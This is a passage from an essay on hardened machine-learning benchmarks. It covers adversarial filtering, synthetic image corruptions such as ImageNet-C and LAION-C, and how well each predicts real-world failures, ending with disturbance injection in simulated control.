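Phang and colleagues tested the effect of the adversary much more thoroughly. They filtered four datasets 18 times each, using a different language model as the adversary each time, and then tested fully trained versions of the same 18 models on all the filtered datasets. Two of the datasets, SNLI and MNLI, use the sentence-pair task, and the other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

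Stronger adversaries produced harder tests, as intended. On unfiltered MNLI, the 18 models scored between 60.2% and 90.8%, and the best seven were within two points of each other. After the strongest adversary had filtered it, all 18 scored within about ten points of each other, and none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%.

The rankings also changed from one adversary to the next. Phang and colleagues say this could mean that filtered data isn't reliable for comparing models, or that a strong filter leaves mostly items on which every model is close to guessing, which makes some reshuffling inevitable. I don't think an evaluator needs to choose between these explanations, because a ranking based on lucky guesses is useless either way. The effect was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance and the stronger ones still tended to come out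 ahead. Those two tests were less saturated before filtering, so filtering distorted the rankings most on the tests that most needed hardening.

Luck can't explain everything, though. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank after a model from the same pretrained base had filtered the items. No model rose, and nearly all dropped several places, except the weakest, which had no room to fall. The tested model and the filtering model shared their original pretraining but were trained on the task separately. This is a milder form of the problem with models A and B, and a safety test built from prompts that an earlier model failed could penalise other models from the same base in the same way.

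Oddly, the weakest models did slightly better on three of the datasets as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb, and that a weak adversary selects the items that break those rules. A strong adversary gets those items right, so they drop out of the test and no longer lower the weak models' scores.

The penalty doesn't seem to apply to every model related to the filter. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, with an image classifier called EfficientNet-B7. The four EfficientNets they tested lost 21 to 26 points, while four classifiers of a different design, the ResNets, lost 27 to 32. The smallest EfficientNet rose from last place to sixth out of eight, but the ranking otherwise changed little, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93 before and after filtering. The EfficientNets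 shared the filter's design but not a pretrained base, and all had been retrained on the filtered images, so the result doesn't contradict the one from Phang and colleagues. It suggests that the penalty comes more from shared pretraining than from shared architecture.

Phang and colleagues also measured how much annotators agreed on the items left in the filtered tests. Five people had labelled each MNLI item, and the majority label became the official answer. Agreement with that answer averaged 88.5% on the full test but 73.2%, or about 3.7 of the five people, on the items that survived the strongest adversary. The lowest possible figure is 60%, because an item needs three matching labels out of five to enter the dataset. Agreement was about 91% on the items removed in the first round, whichever model did the filtering.

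Low agreement among annotators can mean that an item is hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues couldn't tell which. If the item is ambiguous, marking a model wrong because it agrees with two annotators and not the other three tells us little about whether it would fail in use. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items, asking models to predict how people's answers divide, and combining several adversaries. Combining adversaries might reduce the penalty for any one model family, but it wouldn't fix the disagreement, because every adversary they tried selected contentious items.

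Much the same happens when people write new items to fool a model. Crowdworkers did this in three rounds for ANLI, a sentence-pair test, with RoBERTa-large as the target in the second and third. Phang and colleagues found that on those two rounds most models scored about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa-large scored clearly worse. A score below chance means that somebody chose the questions by looking at the model's mistakes.

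### The knee in ImageNet-A

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) dealt with bad labels by checking every photograph in their ImageNet-A dataset themselves. They downloaded pictures of 200 kinds of object from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, then ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each picture. They discarded a picture if either version got any crop right or gave the right answer more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a lynx, could appear, and picked clear images by hand.

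Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies. Removing those the ResNet-50s classified correctly left 8,925, and the limit on confusions reduced that to 1,452. The graduate students who checked the pictures chose 80 of these. The finished test has 7,500 images across all its classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of them right, so most of the labels must be correct.

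A ResNet-50 newly trained from scratch scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal pictures of the same objects. DenseNet-121, a different classifier not used in the filtering, scored about 2%. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as proof that image classifiers share weaknesses, such as relying on colour, texture and background. They found, for example, that classifiers associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. I find this convincing because the pictures are real photographs and a person can see what went wrong.

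Even when models share weaknesses, the scores can be hard to interpret. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plots many classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 objects. The plot has a "knee" at ResNet-50. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures score near chance, which is 0.5%, on ImageNet-A. For more accurate classifiers, each point gained on ordinary pictures brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Unfiltered tests showed no such bend. On those tests, accuracy dropped less at first, and better models closed the gap slowly.

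Simple arithmetic would produce a similar knee. Suppose that classifiers' errors are nested, so that a better classifier misses only pictures that a worse one also misses. The adversary misses 10% of all pictures, and those become the test. Any worse classifier misses all of them and scores 0%. A better classifier that misses 9% of all pictures misses 90% of the test and scores 10%. Each further point gained on the full set adds ten points on the test. This is only a rough approximation, because the actual test images came from other websites, but it shows that an eightfold gain needn't mean that newer classifiers have become dramatically more robust.

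If errors were perfectly nested, filtering would widen the gaps between models above the knee without changing their order, but every model below the knee would score zero, so the filtered test couldn't rank them. The errors of models A and B only half overlap, and filtering creates a difference between them that wasn't there. Evaluators should therefore check how much the candidates' errors overlap on the original test before trusting a filtered ranking. This check requires no new data.

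Hendrycks and colleagues propose using ImageNet-A to check whether a training method improves robustness in the real world. Of the methods they tried on ResNet-50, the best, which pastes pieces of one training picture into another, raised its score to 7.3%. But ResNet-50 was also the model used to select the pictures, and the filter had removed those it classified correctly. A method that only moved ResNet-50's errors onto the removed pictures would also raise its score, and could score as well as a method that reduced its errors.

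### SWAG, HellaSwag and tests that keep moving

A filtered test can also become easy again quickly. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) gave models the start of a video caption and asked them to choose the most likely of four endings. The right ending was usually the real caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. The filter selected wrong answers rather than questions. The language model wrote 1,023 candidates for each question. A group of small classifiers then tried to spot the fakes, and the procedure repeatedly swapped the easily spotted ones for others that fooled the classifiers.

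By the end, these classifiers scored close to chance. The best model Zellers and colleagues tested on SWAG scored 59.2%, while people scored 88%. BERT came out two months later and scored 86%, according to Taori and colleagues. Zellers and colleagues had warned that subtle artefacts probably remained, since the classifiers used only stylistic features.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) showed in *HellaSwag* that BERT had done well on SWAG mostly by learning to recognise machine-written text. BERT still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone, without the start of the caption, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words in each ending. Guessing would give 25%. When they repeated the filtering with BERT as the adversary, its accuracy on SWAG's pool of endings never fell below roughly 75%, so the problem was in the endings and filtering could not fix it.

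SWAG's scores were therefore misleading in both directions. The 59% score made the task look hard for machines, but the small classifiers had only missed clues that a better model could find. The 86% score made BERT look almost as sensible as a person. Neither score is much help in predicting how often a model would choose an absurd continuation outside the test.

HellaSwag uses a better language model to write the wrong endings, uses BERT as the adversary, and draws on how-to articles as well as video captions. People scored 95.6% on it. BERT scored 47.3%, the best result of any model, even though BERT had done the filtering. So a model used as the adversary can still rank first, at least when it is well ahead of the others. The adversary's strength also affected scores a lot. When a smaller version of BERT did the filtering, the large version scored 63% on the how-to questions.

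Zellers and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should evolve along with the models. Once HellaSwag is solved, they would build another test in the same format, using the best available models to write and filter the wrong endings. This keeps a test hard, and a model that keeps failing new versions probably hasn't mastered the task. But it doesn't help forecast real-world failures. BERT failed 14% of the time on SWAG and 53% on HellaSwag. The two tests differ mainly in how the wrong endings were made, and users weren't involved in making them.

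### Removing named cues instead

Filtering helps by removing artefacts, and most of its problems come from letting a model decide what counts as one. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) name the artefacts in advance and remove only those. They work on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The current version has 790 pairs of answers, and the model has to pick the true answer over the false one in each pair.

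A simple classifier with no access to the question told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, using only six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long the words are, and how varied they are. Negation was the most informative. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it rates a random true answer above a random false one, was 0.715. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the features reveal nothing.

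Namjoo and colleagues' method, Audit-Prune, scores each pair by how strongly it reinforces the overall pattern. It removes the one that reinforces it most, refits the classifier, and repeats until the AUC is at or below a chosen limit, here 0.53. Then it restores any removed pairs that don't push the AUC over the limit. This left 476 pairs. They compared this subset with subsets of the same size chosen by AFLite and at random, and checked how well each preserved the original ranking of 14 language models.

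| How the 476 pairs were chosen | AUC from the six features | Spearman correlation with the full test |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.715 | 0.945 |
| AFLite | 0.603 | 0.951 |
| Audit-Prune | 0.528 | 0.915 |

Audit-Prune removes more of the six cues than AFLite does, but that result was almost guaranteed because Audit-Prune was built to remove those six. AFLite may have removed other artefacts that the table doesn't measure. The correlations are too close to separate the methods, since they varied by about 0.04 across random subsets alone. None of the three changed the ranking of the models the way strong adversaries did on MNLI.

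The bigger advantage of Audit-Prune is that it doesn't use a language model as its adversary, so no model is at a disadvantage for being related to the adversary. Anyone can also inspect the six features and object to them. Namjoo and colleagues themselves raise a good objection to the negation feature. When a question is about a misconception, the true answer is often "no", so some of the discarded pairs may have been fair. Six features also won't catch everything. Namjoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model, trained to choose between the answers without seeing the question, reached 83% on this version of TruthfulQA.

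They also tested whether the cues cause errors outside the benchmark. They trained nine classifiers, built on different language models, to recognise true answers, using either all of TruthfulQA or the cleaned version. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new questions whose false answers had the negations, hedging and length that usually mark true ones. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% after training on the full set and 45.0% after training on the cleaned one. Five of the nine improved by more than chance would explain. On another 131 questions, with answers written in a natural style, cleaning made no clear difference to any of the nine. The cues seem to cause failures mainly when true answers are written in the style typical of false ones and false answers in the style typical of true ones. How much this matters in practice depends on how often people encounter such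 answers.

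## Adding noise, blur and weather to images

Corruption makes an image test harder by damaging every picture, for example with noise, blur or artificial snow, whereas filtering removes the easy pictures. Photos taken in real use can also contain noise, blur or snow, so the classifiers that do worst on corrupted pictures might also fail most in use. Several research groups have tested this, and their results seem to conflict.

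### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation pictures of ImageNet and applied 15 corruptions to them:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
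- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of every picture. Where possible, the damage, such as fog, also varies from picture to picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because they wanted to measure how classifiers perform on kinds of damage that weren't in their training data.

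The score for one corruption is the corruption error, or CE:

CE = 100 × (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, serves only as a baseline. Dividing a model's errors by AlexNet's keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the total. The average of the 15 resulting values is the mean corruption error (mCE), and lower is better.

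ResNet-50 has a CE of 75 for defocus blur, meaning its error is 75% of AlexNet's. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) gives ResNet-50's average error on the blurred pictures as 61%, so AlexNet's must be about 81%. But ResNet-50 was already well ahead on clean pictures, with an error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Blur raises ResNet-50's error by about 37 points and AlexNet's by about 38. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative score, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing, and by that measure classifiers had barely improved since AlexNet. They had become more accurate, but damage to the pictures still raised their error by about as much as before.

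Ranking the seven networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's main results by clean error gives nearly the same order as ranking them by mean corruption error (mCE), with a Spearman correlation of 0.93.

ImageNet-C also has the weighting problem that affects other hardened tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness by weighting each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the real world, but their score gives all 15 the same weight. Frosted glass therefore counts as much as JPEG compression, which affects a huge share of the pictures online. Three of the 15 corruptions are kinds of noise, and the seven networks rank in the same order on all three, apart from one tie. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting software, checks for this kind of repetition by calculating how similarly each pair of corruptions ranks the models and flagging similar pairs as potentially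 redundant.

### Why ImageNet-C stopped separating models

ImageNet-C worked as a test of unfamiliar damage because the ImageNet training pictures were mostly clean. Later models learned from web pictures, many of which are blurry, grainy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar damage. They also cite earlier work that found some training methods did well on ImageNet-C only because the artificial distortions they added to training pictures resembled the ones in the test.

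On a simplified version of ImageNet-C with 16 categories, the models' average accuracy stayed near or above 60% even at the harshest severity, and the better models' scores levelled off. *SwordBench* (2026) reports something similar for CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web. Only Gaussian noise and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across versions of CLIP, so the other corruptions were no longer much use for comparison.

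A model that handles blur well because it trained on millions of blurry photographs will probably handle its users' blurry photographs well too, so its high score on ImageNet-C is still an accurate prediction. But the score no longer measures how the model copes with kinds of damage it has never seen. Li and colleagues wanted to measure that, so they needed images with more unusual damage.

### LAION-C, a second hardening

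LAION-C has six distortions, which Li and colleagues designed to be very rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces small tiles of the picture with other pictures of a similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts segments of the picture and its colour channels, and lays horizontal lines over them.
- **Vertical lines** rebuilds the picture from bent vertical strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
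- **Stickers** pastes patches of other images onto it.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five intensities. Li and colleagues tuned the strongest until either people or a ViT-B, a fairly standard modern classifier, did no better than guessing, which is about 6% accuracy with 16 categories. The weaker intensities cover the range between near-perfect accuracy and guessing. With 273 pictures per category, the test has about 131,000 images, enough to make a three-point difference between models statistically significant.

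Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. The first is the search for similar pictures. The second is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, which put LAION-C at about 70 from the LAION pictures and ImageNet-C at about 40. The third is that models do worse on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had increased the distortions until a model failed. Heavy enough blur would also be hard for a model trained on many blurry pictures.

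The researchers tested 58 vision models, and ran GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset. They also showed 19 people distorted pictures in a dark laboratory, for 2.5 seconds each, and collected 11,400 answers. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the test. The models were far ahead on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard, but people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The models also made different mistakes from people. On a scale where 0 means that two observers' errors overlap no more than chance and 1 means that they make the same errors, models and people scored between 0 and 0.4. A person would therefore be a poor judge of whether a model will get a distorted picture wrong.

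Accuracy seems to vary more between models on LAION-C than on other benchmarks. For nine models pretrained on LAION-2B, Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 27% in accuracy, compared with an average of about 10% on other common tests of unfamiliar images. But they ran the models at all five distortion intensities, so the 27% may include differences between intensities as well as between models. A single model whose accuracy fell in equal steps from 100% to 20% would have a standard deviation of 28 points. Their plot of individual models is better evidence, since it shows large differences on LAION-C among models that score about the same on ImageNet-C.

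A developer could also close most of these gaps by training on the distortions. Li and colleagues did this with one large model to check that the damaged pictures still held enough information to be recognisable. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. Its average accuracy across the six distortions rose by about 30 points, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. The researchers suspect the model learned to use features that people wouldn't, and they ask others not to train on LAION-C. A developer who ignored that request could lead the ranking with a model that was no safer in use.

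### Which failures should LAION-C forecast?

Li and colleagues call LAION-C a proxy for unseen challenges. The corresponding real-world failures would be errors on image damage that nobody planned for. A car's vision system might misclassify a sign seen through a cracked lens, or a factory's classifier might misjudge a part after a software fault scrambles the picture. Li and colleagues compared LAION-C with other benchmarks, and compared models with people on the same distorted pictures, but they didn't measure any failures like these.

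These six distortions almost never occur in real use. Cameras don't produce mosaics of other photographs, for example. The ranking can therefore predict failures only if robustness is general, meaning that a model that performs well on one strange distortion also performs well on others. Researchers were already debating a version of this empirical claim five years before LAION-C.

### Effective robustness

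Researchers have to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy before they can test whether it is a general trait. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted data, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but its score drops 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

Their solution is to compare each model with the usual trend. They plot standard models, trained without any special attempt at robustness, with standard accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, and fit a line. (They rescale both axes first so that the line fits well near 100%.) The line gives β, the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with a given standard accuracy. Then

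effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose the line predicts 69% for a model that scores 80% on the standard test, and 80% for one that scores 90%. The first model then has an effective robustness of 75 − 69 = +6 points, and the second has 76 − 80 = −4.

A model with high effective robustness can still be a worse choice than an ordinary one. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained models, which are trained on pictures with tiny changes designed to fool them. On one test made from video frames, these models were on average 6.7 points above the line. But adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower on the frames than the same network without it.

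For hardened benchmarks, though, effective robustness is the right measure, because a harder version helps predict failures only if it adds information that the standard scores don't provide.

### Corrupted pictures and new photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 38 corruptions and several adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image calculated to fool the specific model being tested. They also used unaltered photographs from other sources. The most important set of these was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had collected by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set.

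For the 78 standard models, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, with an r² that rounds to 1.00. For the remaining models, many of them specially trained for robustness, Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with robustness to synthetic changes. The Pearson correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation, so a model that was unusually good with noise and blur was only slightly more likely to be unusually good with new photographs. Some individual corruptions predicted better than the average of all of them, but none did so consistently.

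These results count against a general robustness trait, but ImageNetV2 is an odd place to look for one. Its photographs aren't especially noisy, blurred or foggy, so training with noise had little chance to help. The models also differed very little in effective robustness. Among those more accurate than ResNet-50, the largest value that Taori and colleagues highlight on these shifts was 2.1 points, followed by 1.5 and 1.1. With differences this small, random error can hide a real relationship. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a reanalysis which found that most of the apparent drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 came from statistical bias in how its pictures were selected. Correcting for that bias reduced the drop from between 11 and 14 points to 3.6.

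### Real blurry photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues responded to Taori and colleagues by comparing artificial blur with real blur. They searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet objects together with the word "blurry", and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. They then compared models' errors on these photographs and on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur. Error rates for seven of their ten models are shown here. AugMix and DeepAugment are training methods that distort the training pictures in ways that don't overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions.

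| Model | Clean pictures | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| with 10 times more training data | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| with AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| with DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| with AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| with adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-152, a larger model | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

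Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the real photographs, and adversarial training hurt on both. Across the ten models, the Spearman correlation between performance on synthetic blur and performance on real blur is about 0.94.

Accuracy on clean pictures doesn't explain this. The model with both AugMix and DeepAugment is slightly worse on them than plain ResNet-50, yet its error rate on real blur is 7 points lower. If we leave out the adversarially trained model, which is much worse than the rest at everything, error on real blur has a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with error on synthetic blur across the other nine models, but only about 0.25 with error on clean pictures. So for this one condition, the hardened test gave information about real failures that the original test didn't. This is stronger support for ImageNet-C than the general claim that robustness "transfers",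 because it holds up against the objection that Taori and colleagues raised.

Results on synthetic blur predict how models rank on real blur well, but they predict the size of improvements poorly. Combining AugMix and DeepAugment reduced error by 20 points on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur. However, four of the models in the table are within 0.6 points of each other on real blur, which is too close to rank them using 1,000 photographs.

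Hendrycks and colleagues call their results "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, but the direct comparison covers only blur. In another experiment, they trained classifiers to recognise types of shop from North American street photographs and tested them on shops in France. The error rate roughly doubled, from 27.2% to 56.7%, and none of the training methods helped much. DeepAugment, which had cut errors on real blur by 4.5 points, raised them by 2.4 points on the French shops. The comparison is imperfect because the networks in the two experiments had different training data, but a developer who chose a training method by its ImageNet-C score would have had fewer errors on blurry photographs and more on the French shops.

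### Real snow, fog and night

Driving allows a broader check because researchers have photographed streets in several kinds of bad weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) studies semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The usual score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas for each label, divided by the total area they cover together, and averaged over the labels.

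All the models had been trained on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes photographed in ordinary weather. Agnihotri and colleagues applied the 15 corruptions to other Cityscapes pictures at severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong for this kind of task. They compared the models' scores on these pictures with their scores on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

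| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. The last two rows are evidence against that. Scores on synthetic fog account for about 12% of the variation in how models handle real fog, so those scores would give a carmaker little help in choosing a model for foggy conditions. Scores on brightness changes account for about 7% of the variation at night.

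The poor result for brightness isn't surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes a picture lighter, while night makes it darker and adds headlights, glare and sensor noise. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes the fog in tests like ImageNet-C as a simplified approximation with fixed settings. In simulators built for driving research, fog obscures objects more the further away they are, so a nearby car stays clear while one further down the road disappears. A model that handles an even haze well may still miss the distant car.

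People can't reliably judge by eye whether a corruption is close enough to the real thing. Synthetic snow looks quite unlike real snow to a person, yet it had the highest correlation. Frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of ice crystals over the scene, predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did. A corruption is close enough if it removes the same information that the models rely on, and only a comparison of scores can show that.

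### How the three studies fit together

Agnihotri and colleagues didn't control for accuracy on clean images. Their models range from U-Net (2015) to large networks from 2023, and newer models tend to be better at everything. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), by some of the same researchers, covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors and reports that models that are more accurate on clean images also tend to do better on corrupted ones. The link was strong for detectors and weaker for segmentation. General quality alone could therefore produce much of the 0.759.

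A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each model's score on the synthetic test is its general ability plus some unrelated strength or weakness of its own, and its score on the real test is the same ability plus a different unrelated quirk. The correlation between the two tests is then

A / (A + Q)

where A is the variance of ability across models and Q is the variance of the quirks. If ability has a standard deviation of 8 points and the quirks 4, the correlation is 64 / (64 + 16) = 0.8. If the evaluator compares only leading models, whose ability varies by just 2 points, it drops to 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2. Controlling for ability completely would bring it to zero. Nothing about the tests has changed between these figures, only the set of models and the question.

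A high correlation across old and new models and a low one for effective robustness can therefore both be correct. The high correlation means that synthetic corruption can be used to separate weak models from strong ones, though ordinary accuracy often works just as well for this. The low correlation concerns equally accurate models, the harder comparison that evaluators face when a benchmark is saturated.

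The correlations that Agnihotri and colleagues found differ too much between conditions for general quality to be the only explanation. The second factor is how closely the corruption matches the real condition. Taori and colleagues used noise, blur and weather to predict performance on photographs with no particular noise, blur or weather, and found almost no connection. Hendrycks and colleagues used blur to predict blur and found a strong connection, even among models with similar clean accuracy. The study by Agnihotri and colleagues included both good and bad matches.

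Models most likely have many separate kinds of robustness. A corruption can predict failures in the condition it imitates, if the imitation is good, but it is little help in predicting failures in other conditions. This suggests that LAION-C is a poor predictor of real-world failures, since its distortions don't imitate any real condition. But these three studies mostly used models trained on ImageNet or Cityscapes, and general robustness could be stronger in models trained on billions of web pictures. Testing that would require a record of real errors for the models that Li and colleagues ranked.

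### Newer tests in driving, drone images and medicine

If the match between artificial and real damage matters, more realistic corruptions should predict real failures better. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, tested this on camera tracking, in which software works out a vehicle's path from video. They compared two neural trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, on damaged versions of the video from one drive. Some versions used simple image filters like those in ImageNet-C. Others used the depth of the scene, so that rain and fog looked different near and far.

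Which system performed better depended on the type of corruption. DPVO had the lower error in 30 of 43 comparisons with simple filters, but DROID-SLAM had the lower error in all 33 comparisons with the more realistic, depth-aware corruptions. An evaluator who used only the simple filters would have recommended DPVO, the system that did worse under realistic corruptions.

Thomas and colleagues then used pairs of corruptions to predict which tracker would do better on real drives. The table shows how much lower DROID-SLAM's error is than DPVO's, in metres.

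| Real condition | Synthetic version | Synthetic lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain and contrast | 17.96 | 16.40 |
| Winter | Fog and contrast | 2.27 | 5.15 |
| Evening | Brightness and contrast | 5.51 | −10.85 |

The tracker that did better on the synthetic versions also did better on the real drives in two conditions out of three. Guessing by coin flip would match at least two of the three half the time, so this is very weak evidence of transfer. The real drives also followed different routes from the synthetic one, and even on clean video the better tracker depended on the route. The close match for rain is probably luck, since Thomas and colleagues warn that errors in metres aren't comparable across routes.

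More elaborate corruptions didn't always predict real performance better. Simple brightness and contrast filters, applied one at a time, favoured DPVO at every severity, as did the real evening images, but the combined version did not.

The same study shows that more severe corruption doesn't always make the task harder. DROID-SLAM's error in depth-aware rain fell from 111.9 metres at the mildest severity to 87.9 at the harshest. Average error can also hide the most important difference between systems, which is whether their failures are easy to detect. ORB-SLAM2, an older tracker, often returned no usable path, succeeding in only 37 of 63 attempts with simple filters. The neural trackers always returned a path, but under the more realistic corruptions it was frequently more than 100 metres off. A car can respond when a tracker returns no path, for example by switching to another sensor,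 but it may get no warning when the path is wrong.

Other researchers are trying to improve the imitations. Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026), in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, point out that most synthetic rain consists of streaks in the air, without puddles or reflections on the road. They cite earlier work in which such surface effects hurt segmentation more than the streaks did. Their method uses estimates of depth and the ground's position to add streaks, puddles and reflections. When 77 people rated the pictures for realism, about 61% of the ratings for the new method were 4 or 5 out of 5. An older method that also produces wet surfaces did about as well, although Tijink and colleagues had first discarded its worst pictures. Such ratings help catch obvious mistakes, but the results for snow and frost show that human judgements of realism can be a poor guide to how models will respond.

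*CrowdCC* replaces human judgement with measurements. Its synthetic rain and snow must fall within the middle 80% of real bad-weather photographs on two visual statistics for each kind of weather. This rules out absurdly heavy rain but, as the paper states, doesn't show that models that fail in synthetic rain also fail in real rain.

A synthetic test can identify the best system and still mislead about how systems fail. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) compares four models that look for road debris in drone pictures, using real scenes and wholly synthetic ones rather than corrupted photographs. Gemini came first on both sets in all 10,000 random resamplings of the pictures. The full ranking was less stable, matching the ranking on real scenes in 71% of synthetic samples of the same size as the real set. All four models also raised more false alarms on the synthetic pictures,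 so a road crew that used the synthetic test to plan for false alarms would have expected too many.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention health workers in Thailand who found that software for detecting diabetic eye disease did worse in the field than in the laboratory. Simulated damage could reveal such weaknesses early, but only if the test measures the right outcome. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) adds simulated scanner faults to brain scans and runs a program that outlines tissue and tumours. It then measures how much the program's outline on the damaged scan overlaps with its outline on the clean one. The paper rightly treats this as a measure of stability, not accuracy, because a program that missed the same tumour on both scans would get a perfect score.

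## Adding noise to simulated control and navigation

A little noise can greatly lower scores in simulated control because a robot that misreads a sensor acts on the mistake, and the action changes what it senses next. A small error can therefore grow until the robot falls over or ends up in the wrong room, whereas a classifier that misreads one blurry photograph makes only one mistake.

### Three places to disturb a controller

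A common exercise in control is the cart-pole. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and a controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. An evaluator can disturb this system in three places:

- Observation disturbances change what the controller reads, such as the pole's angle or the cart's speed. A bad sensor does the same.
- Action disturbances change the push after the controller has chosen it, as a worn or delayed motor would.
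- Dynamics disturbances act on the system from outside. In the cart-pole this is a tap on the top of the pole, and for a drone it would be wind.

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) injected all three in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*. They used four controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. PPO and SAC are ordinary methods, while RARL and RAP train against adversaries that try to destabilise them, which should make them robust. The score at each step is e^(−J), where J grows as the pole and cart move away from their targets, so a perfect run averages 1 and a very poor one averages close to 0.

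They also varied the shape of the disturbance over time. White noise adds a new random error at every time step. A step disturbance is a sudden change that stays, an impulse lasts only two time steps, and sawtooth and triangle waves rise and fall throughout the run.

| Shape | Observations | Actions | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Mild effect | Mild effect | Steady decline |
| Step | Steep drop | Steep drop, latest for PPO | Large drop |
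| Impulse | Almost no effect | Steep drop | Steep drop |
| Sawtooth or triangle | Scores soon near zero | Decline, smallest for PPO | Low scores for all |

Glossop and colleagues conclude that controllers tolerate action disturbances best. That holds for the waves but not for impulses, where a brief false reading did almost no harm and a brief false push toppled the pole. The comparison also depends on units, because action disturbances are measured in newtons and observation disturbances in metres, radians and their rates, with no natural way to convert between them. The researchers chose each range to run from disturbances most controllers could handle to ones that none could. To know which kind matters more for a particular robot, you would have to measure the size of its sensor and motor errors.

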